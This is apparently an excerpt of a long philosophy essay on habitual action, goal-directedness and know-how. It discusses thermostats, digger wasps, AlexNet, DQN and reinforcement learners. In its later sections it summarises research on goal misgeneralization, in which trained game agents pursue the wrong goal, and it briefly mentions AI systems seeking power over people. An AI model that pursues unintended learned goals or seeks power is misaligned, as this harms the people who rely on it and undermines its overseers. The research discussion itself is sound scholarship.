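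The first objection is weaker than it looks, because there are ways to test for such states. If the commuter moves house and drives to the new address on the first evening without thinking about it, her knowledge of where she lives is probably affecting her driving, but if she drives to the old address, it isn't. The second objection is more serious, but the climber's case lacks continuing adjustment as well as deliberation. If the rope had snagged on his glove, his nerves would not have made him shake it free, whereas the commuter steers round a parked van and carries on towards home. A causal theorist could require such adjustment instead of deliberation.

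Bermúdez and Felletti conclude that the objection from habit refutes only causal theories that require deliberation to produce the act or a belief about means to guide it. That seems right, but a more permissive theory explains less. One proposal in the lecture notes is that an event is an action if it is suitably related to either a goal-directed or a habitual process. Habits are not counterexamples to this theory, but only because it includes them among the approved causes. A defender of the theory still has to explain why it excludes reflexes.

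### Guidance and control

Frankfurt stopped looking for a special kind of cause that makes movements purposive. In *Habits in action*, Pollard (2002) discusses Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with the car's speed and direction, so he does nothing. The car is still under his guidance, because he is ready to step in if necessary and more or less able to do so. Frankfurt thought that a bodily movement is likewise purposive because something would correct it if it went wrong, whatever caused it.

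Frankfurt's other example is a spider walking across a table. The spider controls the movements of its legs, so it is active in a way that a person who sneezes is not, and it seems to do this without reasons or intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* presents this as an argument against Davidson, then cites research on spider cognition to raise doubt about whether spiders lack intentions. The doubt is fair, but Frankfurt could make the same argument just as well with a simpler animal.

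By his standard, the commuter's driving is an action, because she would have corrected the car if it had drifted towards the kerb. But her corrections kept the car on the usual road and did nothing about the missed turning. Her guidance of the car is therefore a reason to say that she drove home, but not that she passed the shop on purpose.

Pollard builds an account of habit on this idea. He defines a habitual action as one that the agent has repeated in similar circumstances, performs without deliberating or trying, and could interrupt for a reason. The last condition requires the agent to be able to notice when there is reason to step in, and to be able to do so. On his own walk to work, Pollard might make small adjustments within the habit, such as taking an umbrella or going round a crowd. A flood or a broken leg would be a reason to abandon the walk. These abilities distinguish habits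 from compulsions such as a nervous tic, which the person can do nothing about.

To support the distinction, Pollard adapts a test from P. F. Strawson, asking whether it makes sense to resent or thank someone for what she did. The commuter's partner may well be annoyed, and force of habit is a poor excuse. The commuter could have noticed the turning and taken it, so on Pollard's account she is responsible for driving past, and her mistake is a kind of negligence. But he would not say she did it on purpose. He doubts that habitual behaviour is clearly intentional, and argues that people often act from habit without acting for a reason.

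People have this kind of control over things that are not their own actions. Pollard accepts that a child-minder reading a book has it over the children in the room, but the children's game is not the child-minder's action. He can exclude the game because his definition covers only behaviour that involves the agent's own body. Bermúdez and Felletti report a case from the philosopher Asma that this restriction does not exclude. A patient goes regularly to physiotherapy, where the therapist raises and lowers the patient's arm. The patient can stop this whenever she likes, and it is part of her habit, but she isn't raising her arm. Pollard could answer that the movement is the therapist's behaviour and not the patient's, but then he needs some other account of what makes a movement hers.

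The ability to step in may not be necessary. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a learner driver, Sally, who steers her car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have steered the car to the right if she had shown any sign of going elsewhere. Sally could not have made the car go another way, but she seems responsible for where it went. Pollard replies that only the agent's own powers matter, and that an outsider who can override them reduces her control. But Sally watches the road and turns the wheel just as she would have done alone. The turn seems to be hers because of how she actually steers, rather than because she could have done something else.

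Frankfurt introduced cases of this type in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided. Ezio Di Nucci argues that the cases support this conclusion only if Frankfurt's later account of action as guidance is wrong.

### Choosing from habit

Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, defends a bolder claim, that much of what people do from habit is both intentional and free. He argues against the view that a person acts intentionally only if she sees some good in that particular act. In one example, Chris arrives at a beach in his swimming trunks and finds that nearly everyone is naked. He thinks that he doesn't go naked in public, and keeps his trunks on. In another, Sarah meets an author at a party and has to say what she thought of a chapter she disliked. She thinks that she is no liar, and tactfully tells the truth. Neither weighs the pros and cons, and Owens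 stipulates that neither sees any good in the act. But both make a choice, and their choices are easy to understand.

Owens holds that a person's values can control an act through the habit behind it. Sarah need not believe that honesty will do any good this evening, or even think about whether it is valuable. But if she came to believe that honesty was worthless, she would no longer rely on the habit.

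This makes a habit different from a policy. Suppose someone runs every morning because she thinks it will lengthen her life, and then learns that running is more likely to give her a seizure. It would make no sense for her to carry on just because running is her policy. A habit need not have an original reason of this kind. A person can take a walk on Monday for the sunshine, on Tuesday as a distraction from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row, and by Friday she has a habit of walking. She can walk intentionally next week even if none of those reasons still applies.

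The commuter does not fit this account well. Her habit may be of the right type, since Owens is concerned with habits that people acquire by repeatedly choosing to do something, not with automatic routines such as probing a gap in one's teeth with one's tongue. But people don't usually value driving along a particular road for its own sake. They value it because it leads home, and Owens doubts that such value can make sense of a habitual act when the agent knows that the act will achieve nothing. If the commuter had remembered the errand at the junction, thought "I always go this way" and driven on, her action would have been baffling in a way that Sarah's honesty is not. Owens's account works for honesty and for customs of dress, where people value the habit itself. It explains much less about routes, and probably about most of the habits that psychologists study.

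### Knowing what one is doing

Kalis and Ometto think the search for causes went wrong by assuming that a reason must be something that occurs before the act. They turn to Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*. Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. If a woman is leaning on a doorbell without realising it and someone asks why she is ringing it, she can only say that she didn't know she was, so the question doesn't apply. It still doesn't apply if she hears the bell and works out that she must be ringing it.

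A person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without having to observe herself or infer it, and she knows it as something she herself is doing. She usually also knows what it is for. A cook, for example, knows that she is picking up an onion to chop it, chopping it to make risotto, and making risotto for Christmas dinner. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. The cook has it for as long as she is cooking, even when she isn't thinking about it, just as people know many facts they aren't thinking about. On this view, a habitual act can be intentional even if the person didn't deliberate first.

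Kalis and Ometto's main example is a woman who goes running at nine every morning. The day after she injures her knee, she reaches for her running shoes at nine as usual. If someone asked her why, she could say that she was going for a run, so she is reaching for the shoes on purpose, even if the question reminds her that she can't run. In their contrasting example, Soviet soldiers landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away in perfect formation. The soldiers were arguably unaware that they were marching in formation, and if they could not have said why, they did not do it for a reason.

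Suppose a passenger asks the commuter at the junction why she is going straight on. She can truthfully say that she is driving home, and she knows this without looking at the road signs, so she is driving home on purpose. She does not know that she is failing to stop for toilet paper, so she isn't doing that on purpose. This account resembles Davidson's treatment of the light and the burglar, except that it appeals to the agent's knowledge where he appealed to causes. It describes her mistake more naturally than the other accounts considered here.

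A slightly different slip is harder for Kalis and Ometto to explain. Bermúdez and Felletti imagine someone who sets off to drive her neighbour to the airport and takes the route to her office out of habit. If the neighbour asked why they were on this road, the driver would say that she was driving to the airport, and she would be wrong. Bermúdez and Felletti argue that slips are intentional because a habit guides them, and they doubt that Anscombe's view can allow for this. They assume that guidance by a habit is enough to make an action intentional, which is the point in dispute. An Anscombean can say that the driver is steering on purpose and taking the office road by mistake. But Kalis and Ometto also claim that people cannot be mistaken about how their own actions serve their ends, and the driver seems to be mistaken about this.

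People also invent reasons for what they do. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, participants chose between identical pairs of tights and then said they had picked theirs for its quality. Kalis and Ometto answer that the participants knew they were choosing the pair they thought best, and were wrong only about why it seemed best. That is a good answer, but habits raise a further problem. If someone asks a woman holding her running shoes what she is doing, she can easily work out that she must be going for a run. Kalis and Ometto require her to have known this while she was reaching for the shoes, but they give no way to tell whether she did or only worked it out when asked.

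### Habit, skill and degrees of automaticity

Treating the commuter's drive as simply automatic or not makes the question harder than it needs to be. Bermúdez and Felletti point out that "automatic" can mean unintentional, uncontrolled, inflexible, insensitive to goals or triggered by a stimulus. Each of these features comes in degrees, and behaviour can have one without the others. For example, someone who picks up a coffee cup out of habit still adjusts her hand to the cup's position.

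Christos Douskos distinguishes habit from skill, revising an older distinction by Gilbert Ryle. For Douskos, a skilled person responds to varied circumstances in ways that serve her goals, and this takes attention. A person acting from habit responds to a familiar circumstance in a set way, and to that extent she pays no attention to what she is doing. The commuter uses skill to keep her distance from the car in front, but she goes straight on at the junction from habit. This is why she can seem fully in control of the car while having no idea that she is driving past her errand.

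The distinction between habit and skill also weakens some of the evidence in this debate. Railton supports his view with examples of jazz improvisers and basketball players, who plainly act on purpose. But they are exercising skill, so these examples are weak evidence about the junction case. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since people can perform a habit attentively, as when they make their usual morning coffee with special care for a guest.

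### What a reflex lacks

Each account gives a different reason why driving home from habit is an action and blinking at a puff of air is not.

| What makes a habitual act an action | What the blink lacks | What the agent must have |
|---|---|---|
| A reason or intention causes it in the right way | No desire, belief or intention of hers causes it | Desires and beliefs, or intentions |
| The agent guides it | She does not direct the movement | The ability to correct her own movements |
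| The agent could interrupt it for a reason | She cannot stop it, whatever reason she has | The ability to act for reasons |
| Her view of the act or the habit controls it | She would blink whatever she thought of blinking | Opinions about what is good |
| She knows what she is doing and why | "Why are you doing that?" does not ask for her reason | Knowledge of her own actions and what they are for |

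Frankfurt's account has the most trouble with reflexes. The pupil keeps adjusting to the light, and it corrects itself more reliably than most drivers do, but nobody narrows her pupils on purpose. For a movement to be purposeful, the person has to correct it herself, rather than just having something in her that corrects it. Frankfurt needs to explain what that involves without appealing to the reasons and intentions he wanted to avoid.

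An adult driver has everything in the last column, so the choice of account matters less for her than for an animal. On the causal theory, a rat that passes Heyes and Dickinson's two tests is acting when it presses a lever, but an overtrained rat that fails them may not be, even if it moves in exactly the same way. Pollard, Owens, and Kalis and Ometto all start with an agent who can deliberate, judge her habits or say why she is doing something, and explain how she can act on a particular occasion without deliberating. Their accounts don't easily extend to a creature that never does any of these things.

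Frankfurt's account does cover such a creature, as his spider example shows. But correcting a movement means bringing it back towards some result, and a spider cannot say which result it was after. If spiders guide their legs, something other than their own description of what they are doing must determine what counts as going wrong.

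## Can a system have goals without representing them?

A spider can't report its goal, so if it has one, something else must determine what that goal is. Philosophers usually start from human intentional action, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that this makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. The alternative is to start with the simple cases. We can ascribe a goal to a system that may never deliberate on three main grounds: how it behaves, how much the ascription helps an observer predict its behavior, and what history made it behave that way. None of these requires the system to represent the outcome it brings about.

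### Steering towards an outcome

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. By this definition, a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful. A clock is not, because its movement is orderly but not directed at a final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, because someone can just as well fire it at random. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

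The torpedo works by negative feedback. It uses signals from the target to detect how far off course it is, and steers to reduce the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that voluntary movement depends on the same mechanism. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills, much as a badly adjusted machine overshoots, corrects too hard and overshoots again. This definition of purpose does not require foresight, so it includes both a cat running to where a mouse is going to be and an amoeba merely following whatever attracts it.

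The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later refined the idea. Braithwaite emphasised that a goal-directed system can reach the same outcome from many starting points and by many routes. But a ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom wherever someone pushes it. Nagel therefore required that whatever compensates for a disturbance could also have varied independently of it. This excludes the ball, because the force that returns it follows directly from how far it has moved. A heating system with a thermostat meets the requirement, because the heater could be on or off in any weather and the thermostat matches the heating to the cold.

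So on this account, a thermostat has a goal. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the room returns to 20 degrees. But the thermostat has only one way to warm the room. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the switch stays on and the room keeps getting colder. Like the chicks with the moving food bowl, the thermostat persists without adapting, and the account includes no standard for how much adaptation a goal requires.

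It is also unclear which goal the thermostat has. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room freezes. We could say the thermostat has failed to keep the room warm, or that it has succeeded in keeping its sensor warm. In an ordinary room, both goals fit its behaviour equally well. This problem is more serious with trained networks.

### The wasp and the cricket

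The digger wasp *Sphex* is the best-known example of an animal that seems to have a goal but supposedly doesn't. A female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes inside, as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the popular version, one wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett used the story for thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

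Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence was mixed from the start. Henri Fabre, who reported the experiment in 1879, repeated it forty times with one wasp. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repeats. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American species and never got more than seven repeats. The story reached cognitive science through a 1963 book by an engineer, Dean Wooldridge, who left out the Peckhams' result, although his apparent source gives it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

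Jane Brockmann's 1985 test was the most careful. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the whole routine every time, ten broke out of it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann also thought going back in was useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. In some species, the wasp uses the trip inside to turn round. Walter Teschner watched a wasp of another species on a steep slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding away. After six failures, she held it above the entrance, braked it with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

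Even the wasps that never broke out of the loop have a goal under the feedback account, because they corrected the prey's position 15 times and always drew it in when Brockmann finally left it where they had put it. The wasps that did break out both persisted and adapted, and a thermostat cannot adapt. The cricket test is therefore weak evidence that the wasp has no goal.

It doesn't show that the wasp represents a well-stocked burrow either. Better evidence on that question comes from the Baerendses' work on a related wasp that looks after several nests at once. When she inspects a nest, the number of caterpillars she finds affects how many she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. She must therefore retain some information about the state of the nest while she is away. This doesn't settle whether she also represents what her trips will achieve.

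### Goals as aids to prediction

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the words "may be interpreted" made their definition vague. Dennett put interpretation at the centre of his account. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts a version of Dennett's account on which a system has a goal if ascribing the goal helps to predict, understand or control what the system does. No further inner state is necessary. Someone who plays against a chess program can anticipate its moves by supposing that it wants to capture her queen, without knowing anything about its code. Supposing that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right has no such use, so on this account the calculator does not have that goal.

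On this account, goals are not a matter of taste, because the pattern that makes the chess program predictable exists whether or not anyone notices it. But how useful it is to attribute a goal to a system varies, and depends partly on what else the observer knows. Someone who can't see a thermostat's wiring may find it helpful to suppose that it wants the room at 20 degrees, while an electrician has no need to. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets a stricter requirement, that agency be indispensable to the explanation. A thermostat doesn't meet it, because its behavior is easy to explain without a goal.

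A stricter version appears in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which informally characterises agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse looking for cheese would stop adjusting where it goes if its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese. An experimenter can check this in much the same way as with an omission schedule.

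The thermostat with a cooler attached fails this counterfactual test. Yet the engineer who designed it would have wired it differently if heaters had cooled rooms, so it was the engineer who adapted to the effects of switching on the heater. Similarly, a species adapts over generations to the effects of an inherited reflex, though no individual does. A neural network adapts during training but can no longer do so once its engineers have fixed its connections. The result of the test therefore depends on whether one includes the process that produced the system, which is a good reason to examine that process directly.

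### Behaviour governed by what it responds to

Biologists use history to explain functions. On a standard view, the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for that effect. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that learning also preserves things because of their effects. But not every such history creates a function. If a gas hose leaks and the fumes poison everyone who comes to mend it, the leak lasts because of its effects, but poisoning people is not its function. A heart can also have a function without being an agent, so an account of goals must say which kind of history gives a whole system a goal.

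The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and he tried to explain this without assuming that the system deliberates. As Butlin sets out the theory, a type of behaviour B counts as action if it meets three conditions:

1. Some type of internal state, R, correlates with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

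Suppose a bird has a visual state that occurs when a red pellet is in view. While exploring, it pecks at a red pellet and finds it good to eat. After several such meals, the visual state triggers pecking. The bird learned this connection because the state occurred when red pellets were present, so the state now serves as an indicator of them. Dretske was willing to call it the bird's belief that there is a red pellet in front of it. (Whether such an indicator amounts to knowledge is a separate question.) Thought governs the behaviour in the sense that the correlation between the state and red pellets helps explain why the bird pecks.

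Here the bird represents the pellet but not the pleasant meal that follows. Dretske's conditions require a system to register its circumstances but not to represent the outcome, so the overtrained rat pressing its lever can meet them.

The thermostat fails this test of agency because it did not learn. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, fails for the same reason. It presumably has an internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change, but it inherited that connection. Dennett asked why learning should matter so much when evolution and design can set up the same relation between a condition, an internal state and a response. Replying that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents does not answer him, because whether they are agents is the point in dispute.

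Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that an agent must control what it does, so the mechanism that produces its behaviour must be its own, and it can only become so through learning. His example is a small program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows a left or right arrow before each step. At first the arrows mean nothing to the program, but each successful block strengthens the connections that led to it, until the program moves to the correct place. The program contains no representation of reasons or intentions. Still, its response to a left arrow comes from its own history rather than from a decision by its programmers.

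This supports the learning requirement, though the requirement has awkward consequences. Räz accepts that nobody is an agent at birth. An animal that performs a complicated task correctly the first time, purely by instinct, would not be acting either, however well it corrected its mistakes along the way. The programmers still chose the learning rule and what counted as success, so the mechanism belongs to the program only to a degree.

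### An image classifier and a game player

Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement but argues that his conditions are too weak. AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigned a probability to each category for each image, and an algorithm adjusted its connections to make the correct label more probable. After training, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with images of pandas. AlexNet has learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs, and it learned this because the pattern correlated with pandas. It therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything, even though it has a function, as a heart does.

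Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people. DQN received the screen image and changes in the score, and learned by Q-learning. AlexNet's feedback contained the correct answer, but DQN's contained only a reward and the next screen. DQN's moves also partly determined what it would face next, whereas AlexNet's answers had no effect on which image came next.

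DQN could learn to choose moves for what they made possible later. Suppose one move scores 1 point immediately and leads to no more, while another scores nothing but leads to a position from which the player can score 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stored value of the second move rises towards 9 as credit for the 10 points passes back to it. The learner then gives up the immediate point. It can do this without representing the 10 points or predicting the position they come from.

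On Butlin's amended definition, something is an agent if and only if it responds selectively to at least some of its inputs because of a process that involves learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if it is influenced by information about how outputs lead from one input to the next, and if it functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction. In this sense, all agents have goals, and only agents do.

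The definition excludes some systems that can learn or plan. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. Räz's defender may not be one either, if blocking an attack doesn't affect which arrow comes next. A program that searches for the best route through a model its programmer supplied can plan, but it isn't an agent, because it has learned nothing. DQN gradually becomes an agent during training and remains one if its engineers later stop it from learning, because its outputs still result from that training.

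Engineers could record what DQN does in each situation and use those records as labelled examples to train a second network, much as AlexNet was trained on labelled images. The copy would play in the same way, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its own training did not depend on the results of its moves.

| System | Corrects itself towards an outcome | Easier to predict if one ascribes a goal | Learned to respond to what an internal state indicates | Learned which outputs pay off later |
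|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | slightly | no | no |
| Robot programmed to get through one maze | yes, if it corrects errors | yes | no | no |
| AlexNet | no | hardly | yes | no |
| DQN | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy of DQN | yes | yes | yes | no |

The difference between DQN and its copy does not matter to someone playing against them, but it does matter to someone who wants to know why they play as they do. DQN moves left in a certain position because moving left there earned it points in the past, whereas the copy moves left because DQN did. Each network's history also determines what counts as a mistake. For DQN, a mistake is a move that loses points, while for the copy it is a move that DQN would not have made. These are good reasons to care about history, but not to deny that the copy now steers towards a high score.

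The definition also needs a better reason for requiring learning rather than evolution. Whether a wasp leaves descendants depends on the whole sequence of digging, hunting, stocking and closing the burrow, so natural selection does not act on each response separately. Each step survived in the species partly because of what it made possible later, which looks like sensitivity to instrumental value. The wasp may count as an agent anyway, since remembering the state of a nest arguably involves learning, but it would be odd if her purpose in fetching a caterpillar depended on whether she learns.

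Whether a language model is an agent may depend on how it was trained. In 2022, Butlin argued that a model trained only to predict the next word in existing text is not an agent, because its predictions don't affect the text it sees next in training. When further training by reinforcement learning rewards a model for a whole reply, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next word, and an early word can be reinforced for what it made possible. By the amended definition, such training could turn a predictor into an agent without changing the network's architecture.

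### Grades of agency

Many of these disputes are easier to resolve if agency comes in kinds or degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem to show genuine agency, and that the causal theory of action, which explains action through desires, beliefs and intentions, does not account for it.

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that also search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something one may reasonably call action for reasons. The planner in the lever-and-chain example represents that the chain gives grain and that grain is still worth having, and it pulls the chain for those reasons. The model-free learner can't separate what the lever does from how good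 that result is, so it can't reconsider pressing when only one of the two has changed. This difference remains even if the learner's high number for the lever is itself a reason to press it.

Dung thinks this sets the standard for acting for reasons too low. Psychologists call searching through a model goal-directed control, and an unconscious process that calculates how to move an arm might do it too. He holds that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them, but he leaves open whether there are simpler ways to achieve intentional agency.

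Dung calls this ability intentionality and makes it one of five dimensions on which he places a system. The others are goal-directedness, autonomy (starting activity without outside intervention, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge), efficacy (affecting the world without needing a person to carry out its outputs) and planning. If one system ranks higher on autonomy and another on planning, there may be no answer to which is more of an agent. Agency of any kind requires minimal goal-directedness, which Dung says a system has if attributing goals to it is useful for predicting its behavior. Bacteria therefore have it without having learned anything. A model-free learner gets a minimal score for planning because it has learned to give up reward now for reward later, although it doesn't search ahead when it chooses.

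The dimensions help to make some ethical claims more precise. On the dominant view, a being matters morally for its own sake if it is sentient, meaning that it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Several philosophers have suggested that some form of agency might be enough without sentience. Dung does not endorse this, but he asks which form that would be. Minimal goal-directedness is necessary for any interests based on agency, but it is not sufficient, because a system can seek out a state without its interests mattering to it. Long-term planning brings interests in the future, which may be part of what makes death bad. The best candidate is probably the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them, since a being that does this adopts an attitude of care towards them. The lever-pressing learner lacks this ability, and no one has a duty to help it just because it has a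 goal.

He also links agency to the danger that an AI system might seek power over people. Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning would all make it easier for the system to seek power, but it is unclear how reflecting on its own reasons would affect this.

In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) argues for a stricter definition of agency. The essential property of an agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to make counterfactual models of what would happen if it acted in one way or another. Under this definition, a person who drives home without thinking is still an agent, because she has the ability even while she isn't using it. The model-free learner with four stored numbers is not an agent, and DQN is one only if it learned such a model in training without being explicitly trained to.

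The proposal identifies an important ability, but it is less convincing as a criterion for agency. A program could choose the same moves as DQN by searching through a model it has learned. Both would give up immediate points to reach better positions because of what they have learned about the results of their moves. The program with a model can adjust sooner when the value of an outcome changes. This is a good reason to call it a more capable agent, or one that acts for reasons, but it doesn't seem enough to deny that DQN acts at all.

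### Which goal did the policy learn?

Even if a trained policy has a goal, it may not be the one its trainers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents were still good at getting past obstacles, but they often ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

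During training, an observer could have said with equal justification that the agent wanted the coin or that it wanted to reach the end of the level. In the new levels, the two descriptions predict different behavior. On the feedback account, the goal is the end of the level, since the agent overcomes obstacles until it gets there. The goal is the same on the predictive account, because someone who expected the agent to go for the coin would now be wrong. On the historical account, the agent's moves persisted because they led to reward, which came from the coin, so the goal is still reward and the agent is failing to achieve it.

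These answers conflict only if "the goal" has to name a single thing. What training selected for and what the policy now steers towards are different facts. We need the first to judge whether the training worked, and the second to predict what a policy with fixed connections will do in an unfamiliar level. The history of reward can be misleading about what the policy steers towards. If the agent keeps learning, the two may match again, because running past the coin no longer brings reward.

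It is also not obvious that the agents were trying to reach the end of the level. They might only have learned to keep moving right, which is a direction rather than an outcome. To tell the difference, an experimenter would need levels where the route to the end sometimes leads left. Psychologists use the same method with rats.

Another game in the same study shows how agents can keep pursuing a means after it stops serving its end. The agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training, keys were scarce and chests plentiful, so picking up a key was always useful. In the test, keys were plentiful and chests scarce, but the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. The training was sensitive to instrumental value, as the amended definition requires. But if a policy retains only that picking up keys is good, it cannot detect that the reason for collecting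 them is gone.

Researchers can sometimes find part of a learned goal inside a network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a policy that had learned to move a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout, so no single goal described the policy well. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the mouse went by altering the activity in those channels. The policy does represent its target, at least in the sense that an internal state stands for the target's location and guides movement towards it. But a record of the cheese's location does not by itself include information about what would happen if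 the mouse turned left.

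## What kind of knowledge can a learned response contain?

The maze network's record of the cheese's location helps it reach the cheese, and the value of 9 that the model-free learner stores for pressing the lever helps it get the better food. This doesn't show that either system knows something, because a state can carry information without representing anything as being the case, and a system can represent something correctly without knowing it.

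### Information, representation and knowledge

A state carries information about a condition if the two reliably go together. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, though the tree has no beliefs about its age. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) sets out the philosopher William Ramsey's argument that a reliable connection is not enough for representation. The immune system reliably reacts to infections, but nobody thinks its role is to represent them. If every reliable reaction were a representation, finding representations in minds would be no great discovery. Some philosophers disagree with Ramsey and think that simple detectors do represent things when they are part of a cognitive system.

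A representation can also be wrong. If a drought leaves a tree one ring short, only the person who counts the rings is mistaken about its age. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) explains error through function, in the historical sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood. Something can fail to perform its function most of the time. The blink reflex, for example, closes the eye many times for each speck it keeps out. A description is false when the world does not meet the condition its users need in order to succeed in the way they were designed to.

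By this standard, the 9 can be false. Choosing by stored values works as designed only if actions with higher values lead to better outcomes. When the sucrose lost its worth, pressing no longer led to a good outcome, but its stored value was still 9.

The lever's value of 9 might represent an amount of reward, or it might only help to rank pressing above pulling. After two rounds of equal practice at both devices, the learner values the lever at 2.25 and the chain at 1.35. Both values are far too low, but the ranking is correct. After one press for worthless sucrose, the lever's value of 4.5 is wrong, but the learner correctly ranks the chain higher. Since the learner acts on the ranking, it can have the knowledge it needs even when both values are wrong.

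Even a correct value might not be knowledge. Suppose the sucrose has become worthless, but the experimenter makes the lever deliver a new food worth 10 before the learner presses again. The stored 9 is now exactly right, but only by coincidence, like a stopped clock read at the right moment. An account of knowledge has to distinguish this lucky 9 from the 9 the learner had after training.

### Ryle on habit and skill

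A learned response may contain know-how rather than knowledge of a fact. Someone can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to state any useful fact about balance. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that such know-how is different from knowledge that something is the case. He also distinguished habits from skills, which he called intelligent capacities.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer's *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* identifies three differences between habits and skills in Ryle's account. A habit such as tying shoelaces needs little attention, whereas a skill such as mountaineering requires readiness to notice trouble. Habits come from drill, which imposes repetition, while skills come from training that also develops the learner's judgement. Habits produce much the same behaviour in a narrow range of circumstances, but people can exercise a skill in endlessly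 different ways. For Ryle, a habitual performance copies earlier ones, whereas a skilled performance differs because of them, since "the agent is still learning".

The lever-pressing learner doesn't fit neatly on either side. It learns until the lever's value settles at 9, and after that each press is a copy of the last. If the sucrose then becomes worthless, learning starts again but changes only that value. The learner doesn't get better at pressing or find out why a press failed. Ryle also thought that skilled people apply standards to their own performance as well as meeting them. The learner compares each result with a prediction, but it doesn't understand what makes a result good.

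Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that systems trained by reinforcement have a "blended" ability, a third kind alongside human habits and skills. A chess program with fixed rules never adapts, however often an opponent beats it with the same strategy, so its abilities are fixed, like the fragility of glass. A reinforcement learner acquires its abilities through feedback, as people and animals do. Unlike theirs, its abilities don't fade without practice, and engineers can copy them to another machine in one go. The machine doesn't tire, but it may fail after a slight change in conditions that wouldn't trouble a person. Kasirzadeh and McGeer consider the abilities of simpler learners more like habits than skills, and those of more advanced systems closer to skills. They leave open whether the more advanced systems could respond to reasons.

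These differences are real, but they may not amount to a new kind of ability. Kasirzadeh and McGeer define practice as intentionally doing something close to the target behaviour and then adjusting it in response to feedback. The lever-pressing learner gets feedback, but Kasirzadeh and McGeer don't show that it presses intentionally. If we drop the requirement that practice be intentional, most of the contrast concerns how machines store and copy what they have learned and how far it generalises, which doesn't settle whether it is knowledge.

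### Is know-how knowledge of facts?

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) reject Ryle's distinction and argue that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. In a simple version of the view, someone knows how to swim if there is a way of swimming that she knows is a way for her to swim.

Ryle's most famous argument against this kind of view is a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always requires considering a relevant fact first. People can consider a fact intelligently or stupidly, so they would have to consider another fact before that one, and so on, and they would never act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes two replies. The first is that only intentional actions draw on know-how, as when a clown tumbles on purpose rather than tripping by accident, and considering a fact need not be intentional. The second is that people can use their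 knowledge of a fact without considering it. Carl Ginet gives the example of someone leaving a room who automatically turns the knob and pushes the door. She shows that she knows the door opens this way, even though she doesn't think about it. If Ginet is right, people can act automatically and still be acting on knowledge of a fact.

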